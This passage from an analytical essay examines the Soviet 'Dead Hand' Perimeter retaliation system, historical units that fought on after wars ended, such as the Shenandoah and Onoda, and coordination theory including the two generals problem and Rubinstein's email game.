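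If the communication links were dead, launch authority passed to the crew of a deep bunker. *The Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson as saying that it went to whoever was on duty, bypassing the normal layers of command. According to Beudot, the crew consisted of three officers in a buried concrete sphere. They could in principle refuse to launch, and by most accounts this was the last human check.

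If the crew decided to launch, or if the system needed no decision from them, the command rockets took off and broadcast the launch order in flight. They replaced the cables and radio stations that an attack would probably have destroyed. Korobushin said that the rockets' silos could withstand a blast pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the minimum for ordinary Soviet missile silos. Blair adds that the rockets flew over all the Soviet missile fields for about 30 minutes and could fire the newer missiles directly, without the local crews. If the rockets took off too late, however, there might have been few missiles left to receive the order.

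Bypassing the local crews also removed a safeguard that had already worked. Goldmanis describes a fault in an earlier command system, Signal-M, that wrongly put the rocket forces on higher alert. Many officers doubted the alarm and tried to check it before acting. According to Beudot, officers also often called headquarters during exercises to confirm launch orders, and the designers saw these calls as confusion that Perimeter should eliminate.

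### Why silence was not enough

Once the General Staff had switched Perimeter on, there were four possible combinations of evidence.

| Nuclear explosions detected? | Contact with the General Staff? | Intended result | What might really have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | No launch by Perimeter | A crisis without an attack |
| No | No | No launch by Perimeter | A cable fault, or a conventional attack on the leadership |
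| Yes | Yes | The General Staff decides | A nuclear attack or an accident |
| Yes | No | Authority passes to the bunker crew | A decapitation strike, or a smaller explosion and a broken line |

The second row is the important difference between Perimeter and a system that fires when it loses contact. A power cut or a failed relay station like the one that alarmed Strategic Air Command in 1961 would not have been enough to trigger Perimeter. The drawback was that an enemy who killed the leadership with conventional weapons would not have triggered it either. This may worry Russian planners more today than it did in 1985, since Ryabikhin reports that they fear precise conventional weapons could cripple the country's nuclear forces.

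The two conditions are not independent, because a nuclear explosion can both set off the sensors and break communications, a common-cause failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lines are dead with a probability of 0.95 if an attack has destroyed the General Staff, and 0.001 on a quiet day if the staff is alive. Dead lines are then 950 times more likely if the staff is gone. But after a nuclear explosion close enough to set off the sensors, a surviving staff might lose its lines half the time, and the ratio falls to 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. Silence would then be very weak evidence that the leaders were dead, in the situation where the system relied on it most.

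An accidental nuclear explosion of a Soviet warhead near the sensors could have produced that combination if it also cut the cables. The accident would have had to happen while Perimeter was switched on. That is unlikely in any one crisis, but armed forces move and handle more weapons during a crisis. Podvig (2025) writes that documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents is "virtually nonexistent", though he is fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known.

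A limited American strike is easier to imagine. Korobushin said that American exercises in the mid-1980s simulated firing three to five nuclear weapons at Soviet territory as a demonstration of will. If one of those weapons had landed near a communications centre in a real strike, Perimeter could have launched every remaining missile while the Soviet leaders were still alive and looking for a way to stop the war. Korobushin insisted that Soviet plans called for a full response to any nuclear attack, however small, so he would not have considered this a malfunction. But Burr and Savranskaya report that Soviet military officials also considered proportionate responses. A living leader could have chosen one, but the published sequence does not give the bunker crew that option.

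None of the conditions identified the attacker either. Beudot lists China among the Soviet Union's worries in these years. If a Chinese weapon had destroyed Moscow, the sensor readings and the loss of communications would have been the same as after an American attack. It is not publicly known whether the crew could choose between sets of targets.

### Whether a person still had to decide

The people who worked on Soviet nuclear command disagree about the bunker crew's role.

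| Source | Basis for the account | Did a person have to decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Valery Yarynich, Rocket Forces colonel | Worked on Perimeter from 1984 and visited its bunkers | Yes, the duty officers |
| Varfolomei Korobushin, Rocket Forces general | Was responsible for the force's control systems | No |
| Viktor Surikov, missile engineer | Said he and his staff designed the automatic trigger | Said the military never built the trigger |
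| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff adviser | Worked on Soviet strategy | Said work on automatic triggers stopped |
| Bruce Blair | Interviews with Soviet designers and operators, and with US officials | Unclear; a small team carried out "mechanical procedures" |
| David Hoffman and Nicholas Thompson | Interviews, notably with Yarynich | Yes |

Korobushin said emphatically that light, radioactivity and pressure would together trigger the command rockets, and that "there was no need for anyone to push a button". He spoke of a system already in place in 1992. His rank and job make his account hard to dismiss, but the published record is a summary from notes of a conversation of about an hour. He might have meant only that nobody at the missile silos had to push a button, though that is not the natural reading.

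Surikov contradicted him nine months later. In an interview recorded by Hines and colleagues in September 1993, he said that he had briefed his design to his institute's director and the party secretary for military industry, who both approved it. He said that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and that the trigger "was never realized".

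Surikov knew the design firsthand and had little reason to invent a story in which the military rejected his own work, though it might later have built something similar without his knowledge. Danilevich supports him on the main point. Burr and Savranskaya quote Danilevich as saying that the Soviets found such systems "too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development". But they also report that several interviewees, including Korobushin, said the automatic trigger was deployed for use in a crisis.

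Yarynich is the best witness for the bunker crew. According to Hoffman's obituary of him, he took on Perimeter in 1984, when it was "a troubled system, partially automatic", and got it working. He was also an important source for Blair, Hoffman and Thompson, so their accounts add less independent support than they seem to. Blair's article is also ambiguous, because it describes the apparatus as "totally automated" apart from the small team's procedures. In 2014 he still described it as automating retaliation. A team that carries out mechanical procedures may have no choice to make, although it could presumably stop the launch by refusing.

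The simplest explanation that reconciles most of these accounts is that there were two designs. In an interview that Daily Kos (2009) quotes, Hoffman says that the Soviets drew up plans for a machine with no people in the bunker, decided that it was too risky, and built Perimeter with a "human firewall". This fits what Yarynich, Surikov and Danilevich said from three different positions. Korobushin's account is the main exception. In the 1980s, a launch probably still required a human decision. Yarynich had little first-hand knowledge of the system after that. In 2009 he told Thompson that it was continuously being upgraded and that he was not sure whether the crew would now use a button or some kind of key.

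### Whether Perimeter made leaders less hasty

Yarynich defended the system as a restraint on his own side. Under launch on warning, a country fires when its radars and satellites indicate an attack, before the warheads land, because it may have nothing left to fire afterwards. A leader who trusts Perimeter can wait to see whether the warning is real. WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes another of Thompson's sources, Zheleznyakov, as saying that the point was "to cool down all these hotheads".

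The earlier threshold formula, F / (F + M), gives a rough idea of the effect. If launching by mistake (F) is nine times as bad as holding back during a real attack (M), the threshold is 90 per cent. If Perimeter would deliver the retaliation anyway four times out of five, holding back is only a fifth as bad, and the threshold rises to 9 / 9.2, or about 98 per cent.

In January 1995, Russian radar operators reported an unidentified missile, which was a Norwegian research rocket, and the alert reached Boris Yeltsin's briefcase. FAS says it took the Russians about eight minutes to realise their mistake, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. Perimeter's conditions for launch were not met, because there had been no nuclear explosion. A leader who relied on the system could therefore have ignored the deadline.

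But the Soviet Union did not give up launch on warning when it acquired Perimeter. Korobushin said that the military based all its calculations on launching before the enemy's warheads arrived. FAS found that this posture was still in effect, and regularly exercised, in the late 1990s. The argument also assumes that leaders trusted the system. Surikov said that well-informed Soviet officials did not believe their communications and missiles could survive an attack and respond effectively, so they preferred to strike first if war seemed certain. Perimeter would have done little to reassure such officials. It may have made some leaders calmer in a crisis, but there is no good evidence that it did.

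### Secrecy, and a crew with little reason to refuse

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from *Dr. Strangelove*, a film in which the Soviet Union builds an automatic retaliation system but has not yet announced it. Perimeter had the same flaw, since it could not deter Americans who had never heard of it. Yarynich told Hoffman that keeping Perimeter secret was "utter stupidity". Hoffman thinks the secrecy was also dangerous, and an American planner who believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation might have been more willing to try it.

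Perimeter seems to have been a well-kept secret. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, who had run the CIA from 1993 to 1995, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that" (ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* repeats the exchange).

In The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gives three reasons why the Soviets kept Perimeter secret. They were secretive by habit, they feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system, and they had built it partly to deter themselves. The last reason only partly answers the objection to secrecy, because a secret Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders but did nothing to restrain the Americans. Britain's letters of last resort are a better compromise, because the public now knows that they exist but not what they say.

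Another objection to relying on the human check is that the crew might simply launch. Thompson imagines the officer in the bunker, cut off, with evidence all around him that the enemy has just killed everyone he knows, and holding a checklist he has trained to follow. Beudot reports Hoffman's view that a well-drilled crew would naturally launch. Yarynich was more hopeful. He called the crew a "last layer of sanity" and thought they might see no point in destroying the other half of the world. But when Thompson asked what he would have done himself, he said, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

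A crew can correct the machine only if it has information the sensors lack, or if it refuses on moral grounds whatever the sensors show. One of the three officers might persuade the others to refuse, as Arkhipov may have done aboard B-59. Getting more information would have been difficult. The officers who doubted the Signal-M alarm tried to check it with headquarters, but the Perimeter crew would have received authority because nobody at headquarters could answer. They also had less time than a submarine captain, since more of the missiles they were supposed to launch might be destroyed with every minute they waited.

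### The American rockets

The United States had rockets of this kind first. From the 1960s until 1991, the US Air Force operated the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which in its later years used a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri with radio transmitters in place of their warheads. An officer would have recorded a launch message on the transmitter, and the rocket would have broadcast it to American nuclear forces over a wide area. Korobushin seems to have been thinking of a similar system when he compared Soviet work with an American one, "L-492", that used the president's recorded voice. He described L-492 as a flying command centre, but the Air Force called the rocket system 494L, so he may have mixed up the two.

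The American rockets carried an order that a person had already given, and no sensor could launch them. Crews who received the order still had to check it and fire their own weapons. Perimeter's rockets could signal the missiles to launch without a crew's involvement, and the conditions for launching the rockets themselves included sensor readings and a lost communications link.

Blair argued that the United States had its own version of the doomsday machine, with "less technical gadgetry". American commanders could order retaliation on much the same evidence: lost contact with the national leadership and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Like a bunker crew near Moscow, a general in that position could have been wrong, but he had staff around him and probably several ways to check. More recently, some Americans have proposed an equivalent of Perimeter that would use artificial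 intelligence.

### What is known in 2025 and 2026

Perimeter outlived the Soviet Union. Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was spending heavily to modernise it. But FAS reports that by the late 1990s much of the rest of the command system was at least five years overdue for an overhaul, and that the central system occasionally slipped into a neutral mode in which it could not send orders. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that Perimeter was still in place, at a lower level of alert.

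The firmest statement about Perimeter's status came in 2011, when General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told a Russian newspaper that the system existed and was on combat duty. He was in a position to know, but he also had an interest in making Russian retaliation look certain. Ryabikhin, who reports the interview, adds that the system's characteristics are unknown and that most of what circulates about it is rumour, including the claim that its central component runs on artificial intelligence software.

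Perimeter may well still be on duty in 2026, since Russia has invested in its nuclear command systems and has reason to keep a backup. But this is an inference from a statement made fifteen years ago, and it doesn't establish how the system works today or whether a crew still makes the final decision.

In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded Donald Trump on social media how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be. Trump said the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer. Medvedev was president when Karakayev gave his interview, so he presumably knew a good deal about Perimeter. But he was trading insults with Trump, and he could have made the same threat even if the system had stopped working years earlier.

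## Units that do not know the war is over

A crew that is unsure whether war has begun can keep its weapons locked away and wait, but one that is unsure whether war has ended already has orders to fight and will go on attacking people unless it has a reason to stop. Silence from home is not a clear sign that the war is over, because a warship on the far side of the world expects to hear very little during a war and would hear just as little if its government had collapsed.

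The crew therefore depends on someone telling it that the war is over, and the enemy would like it to believe this even if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the crew had a 90 per cent chance of receiving news of peace if the war had ended, and a 30 per cent chance of receiving false news from the enemy if it had not. The news is then three times as likely in peace as in war, so a crew that had given peace a 5 per cent chance should now give it about 14 per cent. If the news came in a leaflet, a second leaflet from the same aircraft would add almost nothing, since anyone who forged one would forge more.

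Time is also evidence that a war has ended, and the enemy cannot forge it. If a war has a one in a thousand chance of ending on any given day, it lasts a little under three years on average. The chance that it is still going is 97 per cent after a month, 69 per cent after a year, under 3 per cent after ten years, and about 1 in 40,000 after twenty-nine years.

### Shenandoah: old news from the enemy

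The Confederate navy bought the CSS Shenandoah secretly in England in 1864 and sent her to destroy the merchant ships of the northern states. Her crew received some news of the end of the American Civil War but did not believe it. *The Final Confederate Surrender, 150 Years Ago* (Klein, 2015) reports that on 23 June 1865 they captured a whaler, the Susan Abigail, which had newspapers aboard. Robert E. Lee, the Confederacy's leading general, had surrendered on 9 April.

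Emerging Civil War's *Confederates Invade San Francisco?* (2018) says the captured newspapers went up to 17 April and contradicted one another. They reported Lee's surrender, but some also said he was joining another Confederate army to fight on. The first lieutenant, William Whittle, wrote in his journal, "I do not believe one single word." The surgeon, Charles Lining, was less sure, because the papers had printed letters between Lee and the Union commander, Ulysses Grant.

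The papers also carried a proclamation from the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, promising to fight on with renewed vigour. Davis had issued it on 4 April, five days before Lee surrendered, but Whittle later remembered it as a response to the surrender. The crew had made the same mistake, and on 28 June they seized ten more whalers.

On 2 August they stopped the Barracouta, a British ship thirteen days out of San Francisco. When the boarding officer asked for news of the war, her captain replied, "What war?" His newspapers were only two weeks old and reported that Davis was a prisoner and the Confederate armies had surrendered. Whittle wrote that because the news came from an Englishman, they could not doubt it. A neutral captain had no obvious reason to deceive them, and this time the papers gave no reason to think any Confederate army was still fighting.

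The Shenandoah's captain, James Waddell, put his guns below deck the same day, but he did not surrender for another three months. He had stopped attacking ships on the word of a stranger, but he wanted official confirmation before giving up his own ship. He sailed to Liverpool and told the British foreign minister that he meant to "learn the news" and to hand over the ship if he no longer had a government. According to Emerging Civil War's *Captain James Waddell of CSS Shenandoah* (2025), a British naval officer came aboard on 6 November with what Waddell called "official intelligence" that the war was over.

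Waddell had a strong motive to claim ignorance, since an American court might have hanged him as a pirate for any captures he made after learning of the peace. The Spectator wrote on 11 November that by "reliable information" he no doubt meant information he chose to rely on. It added that, by northern accounts, the whalers had clear news of the war's end before they sailed. Time also says that the whalers' crews had read in port that the war was over. But they had read of Lee's surrender, which left other Confederate armies in the field, and the Susan Abigail's newspapers predated Davis's capture on 10 May. The officers' journals also suggest that their disbelief was genuine. Britain's law officers found no grounds for a piracy charge on the facts as Waddell stated them.

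### U-853: an order that may not have arrived

On 4 May 1945 Admiral Karl Dönitz, Germany's head of state after Hitler's suicide, ordered his submarines to stop fighting. The order began "All U-boats cease fire at once", according to MaSS, a Dutch heritage database. It took effect at eight the next morning, German time, which was the middle of the night on the American east coast. At 5:40 that afternoon U-853 torpedoed the coal ship Black Point off Rhode Island. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 047* reports that 12 of the ship's 46 crew died. American warships sank U-853 the next day, killing everyone aboard.

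Many writers have blamed the submarine's 24-year-old captain, Helmut Frömsdorf. Cembrola (2020), in *The Mystery of U-853*, asks why he was willing to risk his boat and crew "for one last kill". Hamilton, in *A Re-evaluation of U-853’s Final War Patrol within the Evolving U-Boat Operations*, thinks Frömsdorf probably never received the order. U-853 had a snorkel and could stay submerged for weeks, but German commanders had warned in November 1944 that long snorkel cruises put heavy demands on the aerials. The boat probably also spent most of 4 May under water or on the seabed, where reception was poor. Hamilton adds that an attack so close to shore was normal for such boats by then, so it doesn't show that Frömsdorf was reckless.

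Hamilton's article, which introduces his own book, reconstructs the patrol from standing orders because there is no war diary for it. By his account, U-853 probably ran its snorkel for about an hour between midnight and 4 a.m. The crew could have heard the order if headquarters repeated it during that hour and the aerial worked. NOAA Ocean Exploration's *Mapping and Assessing Rhode Island's Historic Submarines Using Synthetic Aperture Sonar* says it is unclear whether Frömsdorf missed the order or ignored it, and Sea History (2021) also leaves the question open.

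The behaviour of other submarines slightly supports Hamilton's view. *H-Gram 047* says that U-881, which American forces sank the same day, had probably also failed to receive the order. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Victory in Europe* says that 52 submarines surrendered at sea. If most captains who heard the order obeyed it, an attack is some evidence that the captain had not heard it. Either way, Dönitz gave the boats less than a day's notice, although his headquarters had described their poor reception six months earlier.

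### Hiroo Onoda: news explained away

Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese intelligence officer, landed on the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944. He had orders to fight as a guerrilla and never to surrender or kill himself. He and three other soldiers were still in the hills when Japan surrendered in August 1945, and Onoda stayed there until March 1974.

Onoda repeatedly received news that the war was over but did not believe it. Late in 1945 aircraft dropped leaflets with a surrender order from General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who had commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines. Onoda's group studied the leaflet and decided it was a forgery. One of the four men walked away in 1949 and later surrendered, which only made the others more cautious. In 1952 search parties dropped letters and photographs from the men's families. Onoda's brother called to him through a loudspeaker, but Onoda concluded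 that the voice was an impostor's. He explains this reasoning in his memoir, *No Surrender* (1974).

Any one of these messages might have been a trick. Onoda's mistake was to assume that the enemy would forge anything needed to deceive him. On that assumption, each new message was as likely in war as in peace, so no number of them could change his mind. His group also created some of its own evidence of war. They raided farms and killed as many as thirty people, so armed Filipinos came looking for them and shot two of Onoda's companions, one in 1954 and the other in 1972.

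In February 1974 a young Japanese traveller, Norio Suzuki, found Onoda and befriended him. Onoda said he would stop only if a superior officer ordered him to. Suzuki went home and helped to trace Yoshimi Taniguchi, a wartime superior who had become a bookseller. On 9 March Taniguchi met Onoda on Lubang and read out an order to cease operations, in the name of an army that had not existed since 1945. Printed orders had not persuaded Onoda, but he recognised Taniguchi and obeyed him.

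Onoda had good reason to demand proof that the war was over before handing over his rifle, but he could have stopped shooting farmers without it. Even if the war had still been going on, Japan would have lost almost nothing if he had stayed hidden and attacked no one.

### Deadlines for peace at sea

The diplomats who ended the War of 1812 between Britain and the United States expected ships to go on fighting after the peace, because news of it could take months to reach them. The two sides signed the Treaty of Ghent on 24 December 1814 and exchanged ratifications in Washington on 17 February 1815. Article 2 set a date for each part of the sea, after which a captor had to give back any ship he took. The dates in the table count from 17 February.

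| Where the capture took place | Days allowed | Last day, 1815 |
|---|---|---|
| Off North America, from 23° to 50° north and out to 36° west | 12 | 1 March |
| Rest of the North Atlantic, the British and Irish Channels, the Gulf of Mexico and the West Indies | 30 | 19 March |
| The North Seas, the Baltic and the Mediterranean | 40 | 29 March |
| South Atlantic, as far as the latitude of the Cape of Good Hope | 60 | 18 April |
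| Everywhere else south of the equator | 90 | 18 May |
| The rest of the world | 120 | 17 June |

On 30 June 1815 the American sloop USS Peacock, under Lewis Warrington, met the Nautilus, a small East India Company warship, in the Sunda Strait off Java. The Nautilus's commander, Charles Boyce, called across to ask whether Warrington knew of the peace. Warrington suspected that Boyce was stalling to reach the shelter of a nearby fort, so he told Boyce to prove it by lowering his flag. Boyce refused. Warrington opened fire, killed six or seven men and took the ship.

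The strait is about six degrees south of the equator, so the 90-day limit applied and the capture was 43 days late. Even the 120-day limit had passed, so the treaty clearly did not allow the capture, and Warrington gave the Nautilus back once he had confirmed the news. USS Hornet, from the same squadron, had captured HMS Penguin in the South Atlantic on 23 March, after the war was over but only 34 days after ratification, which was within the limit.

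The rule settled who owned the Nautilus without anyone having to prove what Warrington knew or believed. But it did not prevent the fight, because the Peacock had left New York in January, before news of the treaty arrived, and Warrington could not have known there was a deadline. A time limit can restrain an isolated captain only if it is in the orders he sails with.

Warrington's test was also poor. A British officer who was telling the truth about the peace might well refuse to lower his flag to a foreign ship, so Boyce's refusal was little evidence that the war was still on. Warrington could have held the Nautilus under his guns and sent ashore for proof.

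### B-88: a recall and its cancellation

The Soviet submarine B-88 left Kamchatka on 28 October 1962, the day Nikita Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles from Cuba. According to Burr and Blanton, its captain, Konstantin Kireev, had orders to sail to Pearl Harbor and attack the base if the crisis turned into a war with the United States. He arrived on 10 November. Four days later Moscow ordered him home, then cancelled that order the same day. B-88 returned to Kamchatka at the very end of December.

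Burr and Blanton interpret the reversal as a sign that Moscow did not think the crisis was over. Their sources are Alexander Mozgovoi's book and interviews with Mozgovoi and with Vadim Orlov, who was aboard B-59 in the Atlantic. Drent notes that Mozgovoi relied on veterans' memories because official records were unavailable, and that his book has some far-fetched elements. The story of the two orders is therefore plausible but thinly supported. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser also says only that B-88 "likely" had a nuclear torpedo.

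If the account is right, Kireev received two contradictory orders within hours. If he had missed the second, he would have sailed home while Moscow believed it had a submarine off Hawaii. He would have done the same if the orders had arrived in reverse and he had followed the latest one. That mistake would have been harmless unless war broke out, but a captain who made the same mistake with an order to attack and its cancellation could start a war. Numbering the messages would solve most of the problem, because a captain who received message 12 after message 13 could see that message 12 was out of date. He could also see if a message was missing. Dates would have served the same purpose for the crew of the Shenandoah, if they had noticed that Davis's proclamation was older than Lee's surrender.

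### Recognising a genuine recall

A recall is an order that cancels an earlier order to attack, fight or stand ready. An enemy planning a surprise attack would benefit from sending a false recall to every submarine on the other side, so there is good reason to protect recalls with codes as strong as those on a launch order. But if the codes are lost in the war, nobody can send a recall that a crew will accept.

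A crew could instead require different amounts of proof for different steps. It might stop attacking and look for confirmation after a plausible but unconfirmed report of peace, but go home or disarm only after receiving a valid code or hearing from several independent sources. Waddell did roughly this after meeting the Barracouta. An enemy could exploit this rule by sending false reports to make submarines pause, but a hidden submarine, unlike a crew under attack, loses little by waiting a few days.

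A valid code shows that a message's sender holds the code, but not that the sender chose freely what to say. Yamashita was already a prisoner when the aircraft dropped his order on Lubang. Defeated leaders nearly always order a surrender under pressure, so a unit that ignored every order the enemy may have forced its leaders to send could never accept an order to surrender.

Even a genuine recall can fail if crews have already acted or don't want to obey. *Victory in Europe* says that on 5 May 1945 Dönitz's staff apparently sent the codeword "Regenbogen" (rainbow), the signal for submarine crews to sink their own boats, and that Dönitz recalled it within eight minutes. Crews still sank another 87 boats that day. Some may not have heard the recall, and others may have thought Dönitz sent it only to satisfy the Allies.

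The safest arrangement is one that needs no recall. Fryklund described such an arrangement for American bombers in 1961, in which crews were to turn back unless they received a further order, so they would not attack if the message was lost.

### Orders that run out

Onoda's orders had no end date. If they had required him to stop fighting after five years unless renewed, he would have had to stop by the end of 1949, whatever he thought of the leaflets. Such an order can end a unit's war even if every message to the unit is lost or disbelieved. Its length can be set, as in the Treaty of Ghent, by allowing enough time for a genuine message to arrive.

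The objection is that if a submarine's authority to retaliate lapses after a week, an enemy needs only to keep it out of contact for a week. A longer limit weakens deterrence much less, because no government could safely plan an attack on the assumption that a hidden submarine would do nothing for, say, sixty days. A surviving government on the submarine's own side would also have those two months to repair a transmitter.

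A British prime minister could set such a limit in a letter of last resort by ordering the captain to permanently hold fire if he has not retaliated within sixty days of losing contact. By then the war would probably be over, and retaliation would achieve little. The captain would still have to judge whether the government had been destroyed, but after the sixtieth day, a mistake about how the war was going could no longer lead him to fire.

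### Who can stop the war

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later became a senior Pentagon official, argued in *Every War Must End* (1971) that governments plan the start of a war carefully but give far too little thought to how they will end it. He also wrote that the decision to stop can split a losing government, because those who want to fight on see those who want peace as traitors.

Japan's surrender shows that convincing units a war is over can take a lot of work even when the head of state is alive. On the night of 14 August 1945, rebel officers occupied the palace grounds in Tokyo and searched for the recording in which Emperor Hirohito announced the surrender. They did not find it, and it aired on the radio the next day. Hirohito then sent princes of his family to overseas commands to confirm the order in person.

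Nuclear war could kill the people who would tell isolated units that the war is over. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken warned that an attack could break up a country's command system and leave its surviving forces without central control. He returned to the problem of ending such a war in a 1987 essay, *War Termination*. If a decapitation strike leaves some submarines or missile crews able to fire, it has also killed the people who could have ordered them to stop. That gives even a ruthless attacker a reason to spare some of the other side's leaders and transmitters. This protection is unreliable because command posts are often close to other targets and an attacker may not know who has authority to negotiate.

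A successor can sometimes give the order to stop, as Dönitz did after Hitler's death. The Confederacy had no successor government, but in June 1865 its former naval agent in Britain, James Bulloch, wrote to Waddell telling him to stop. The British government agreed to forward the letter through its consuls, but it never reached Waddell. Bulloch no longer had a government behind him, just as Taniguchi no longer had an army behind him in 1974. Waddell might still have obeyed, because he knew Bulloch and had no reason to think he was working for the enemy.

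A British captain who has opened his letter of last resort would be harder to reach. If naval broadcasts resume with valid codes, he should treat the letter as void, since there is still a government. It is not publicly known whether the Royal Navy's procedures require this.

The case is harder if a minister has survived with a working transmitter but no codes. The captain would hear an unfamiliar voice announce a ceasefire on an open frequency, and the enemy could send the same message. He could check whether stations in neutral countries were reporting the ceasefire, or ask an ally to vouch for the minister if he could do so without giving away his position. If he could neither confirm the ceasefire nor rule it out, he could still hold his fire and keep listening, since a recall is useful only if it reaches him before he launches.

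## What silence can and cannot settle between separated parties

Headquarters can broadcast a recall to a hidden submarine, but because the crew does not reply, headquarters won't learn whether they heard it, and the crew knows this. Computers on a network also cannot observe one another directly and have to act on messages that may arrive late or never. Since the 1970s, computer scientists and game theorists have proved theorems about what such parties can establish about each other. These theorems hold for any captain or machine that meets their assumptions, but the conditions of a war may not meet them.

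### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, write the first of these levels as E, the second as E², and so on.

Higher levels of knowledge, such as knowing that someone else knows a fact, can change what people do. Halpern and Moses show this with an old puzzle. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each can see the other's mud but not her own. Their father repeatedly asks whether either of them can prove that she is muddy. Both already know that at least one of them is muddy, but with only that knowledge they would answer no every time. If the father first says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, both answer no the first time and yes the second. Each child now knows that the other knows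 there is at least one muddy child, so she can reason that if her own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time.

*Common knowledge revisited* notes that the definition of common knowledge seems to require each person to learn an infinite number of facts. People need not learn these facts one at a time. Halpern and Moses describe common knowledge as a single situation in which everyone knows the fact and knows that they are in that situation. The father created this situation by speaking to both children together. A naval broadcast cannot create it, because headquarters cannot see who is listening.

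### Two generals and a messenger

Jim Gray formalised the coordinated attack problem in 1978. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. In the problem, two divisions of an army hold hilltops overlooking an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, it will lose. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may catch. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too.

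General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. He cannot count on General B until he knows it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. Now B cannot count on A until he knows that the acknowledgement arrived, and so on. Halpern and Moses prove that no number of trips is enough, even on a night when the messenger always gets through. In outline:

1. Suppose that some plan guarantees that the generals only ever attack together. Take the smallest number of delivered messages after which it produces an attack.
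2. That number is not zero, because generals who have heard nothing have no plan to attack.
3. The sender of the last delivered message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. He would therefore also attack if the enemy had caught that messenger and every later one.
4. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other general would also have to attack without that last message.
5. The generals would then have attacked after fewer delivered messages, which contradicts step 1.

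When messages can fail to arrive, a plan that ensures neither general attacks alone also prevents them from attacking together. Halpern and Moses trace this to common knowledge, which means that both generals know a fact, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Under any plan that works, the generals have common knowledge of the attack when they attack, but each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. If messages can fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without them.

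Clocks are an exception. If everyone's clocks show the same time, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock. Generals who had agreed before parting to attack on Tuesday at dawn would not need a messenger. The deadlines in the Treaty of Ghent could have worked the same way if captains had sailed with them in their orders. Without communicating, a crew and its headquarters can both know that a permission has expired.

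No plan can guarantee that the generals will attack together, or even that if one attacks, the other eventually will. But Halpern and Moses suggest that real generals could settle for a high probability of attacking together, which is achievable if messages usually arrive.

### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

Two parties may fail to coordinate even when each message is very likely to arrive. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) describes two players who exchange many confirmations and still behave quite differently from players with common knowledge. The following version has simplified payoffs.

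Two ships, Alpha and Bravo, are considering an attack on a harbour. The harbour is open with probability 0.49, and only Alpha can see whether it is. If it is open, Alpha's radio automatically sends a message. Bravo's radio automatically acknowledges it, Alpha's acknowledges the acknowledgement, and this continues until a message fails to arrive. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of not arriving. The table gives the payoff to either ship.

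| The ship's choice | Harbour open, other ship attacks | Harbour open, other ship holds | Harbour closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At these payoffs, a ship should attack only if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that the harbour is open and the other ship will attack too. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If Alpha sees that the harbour is closed, it holds.
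2. Suppose Bravo has received nothing. Either the harbour is closed (probability 0.51) or it is open and Alpha's message failed (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). Bravo is 99 per cent sure that the harbour is closed, so it holds.
3. Suppose Alpha has sent its first message and received no reply. Either that message failed (0.01) or it arrived and the reply failed (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that Alpha's message failed is slightly more than half, 50.25 per cent, and in that case Bravo holds. Attacking is therefore worth at most 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, so Alpha holds.
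4. Suppose Bravo has received one message, replied and heard nothing more. It is slightly more likely than not that the reply failed. If so, Alpha is in the position described in step 3 and holds, so Bravo holds too.
5. The same reasoning applies after two messages, three messages and any larger number.

On average, 99 messages get through before one fails. By then both ships know that the harbour is open, and each knows that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still hold. Each ship always ends up waiting for a message that does not come. To each, its own last message is always slightly more likely to have failed than the reply, because the other ship could reply only if that message had arrived.

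The result depends on several assumptions:

- Only one ship sees the harbour, so the other depends entirely on messages.
- Messages fail independently, and the radios keep acknowledging until one does.
- Attacking alone costs at least as much as attacking together gains. If a joint attack were worth +3, Alpha could reasonably attack after one unanswered message, provided Bravo would attack on receiving it.
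- Holding is safe whatever the other ship does.
- Each ship is sure that the other is rational, is sure that it is sure, and so on. If Alpha has had one reply and thinks that more than two-thirds of captains who receive such a message attack regardless of this argument, it should attack too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* also uses probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. *Faulty Communication* finds that the conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and more than two players. But it can change if both players receive the news directly. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both in the same way, and they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough. If a scout told both ships about the harbour and each message had an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, a ship that received its message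 would be 99 per cent sure that the other had too, so both could attack.

### A submarine that can receive but not reply

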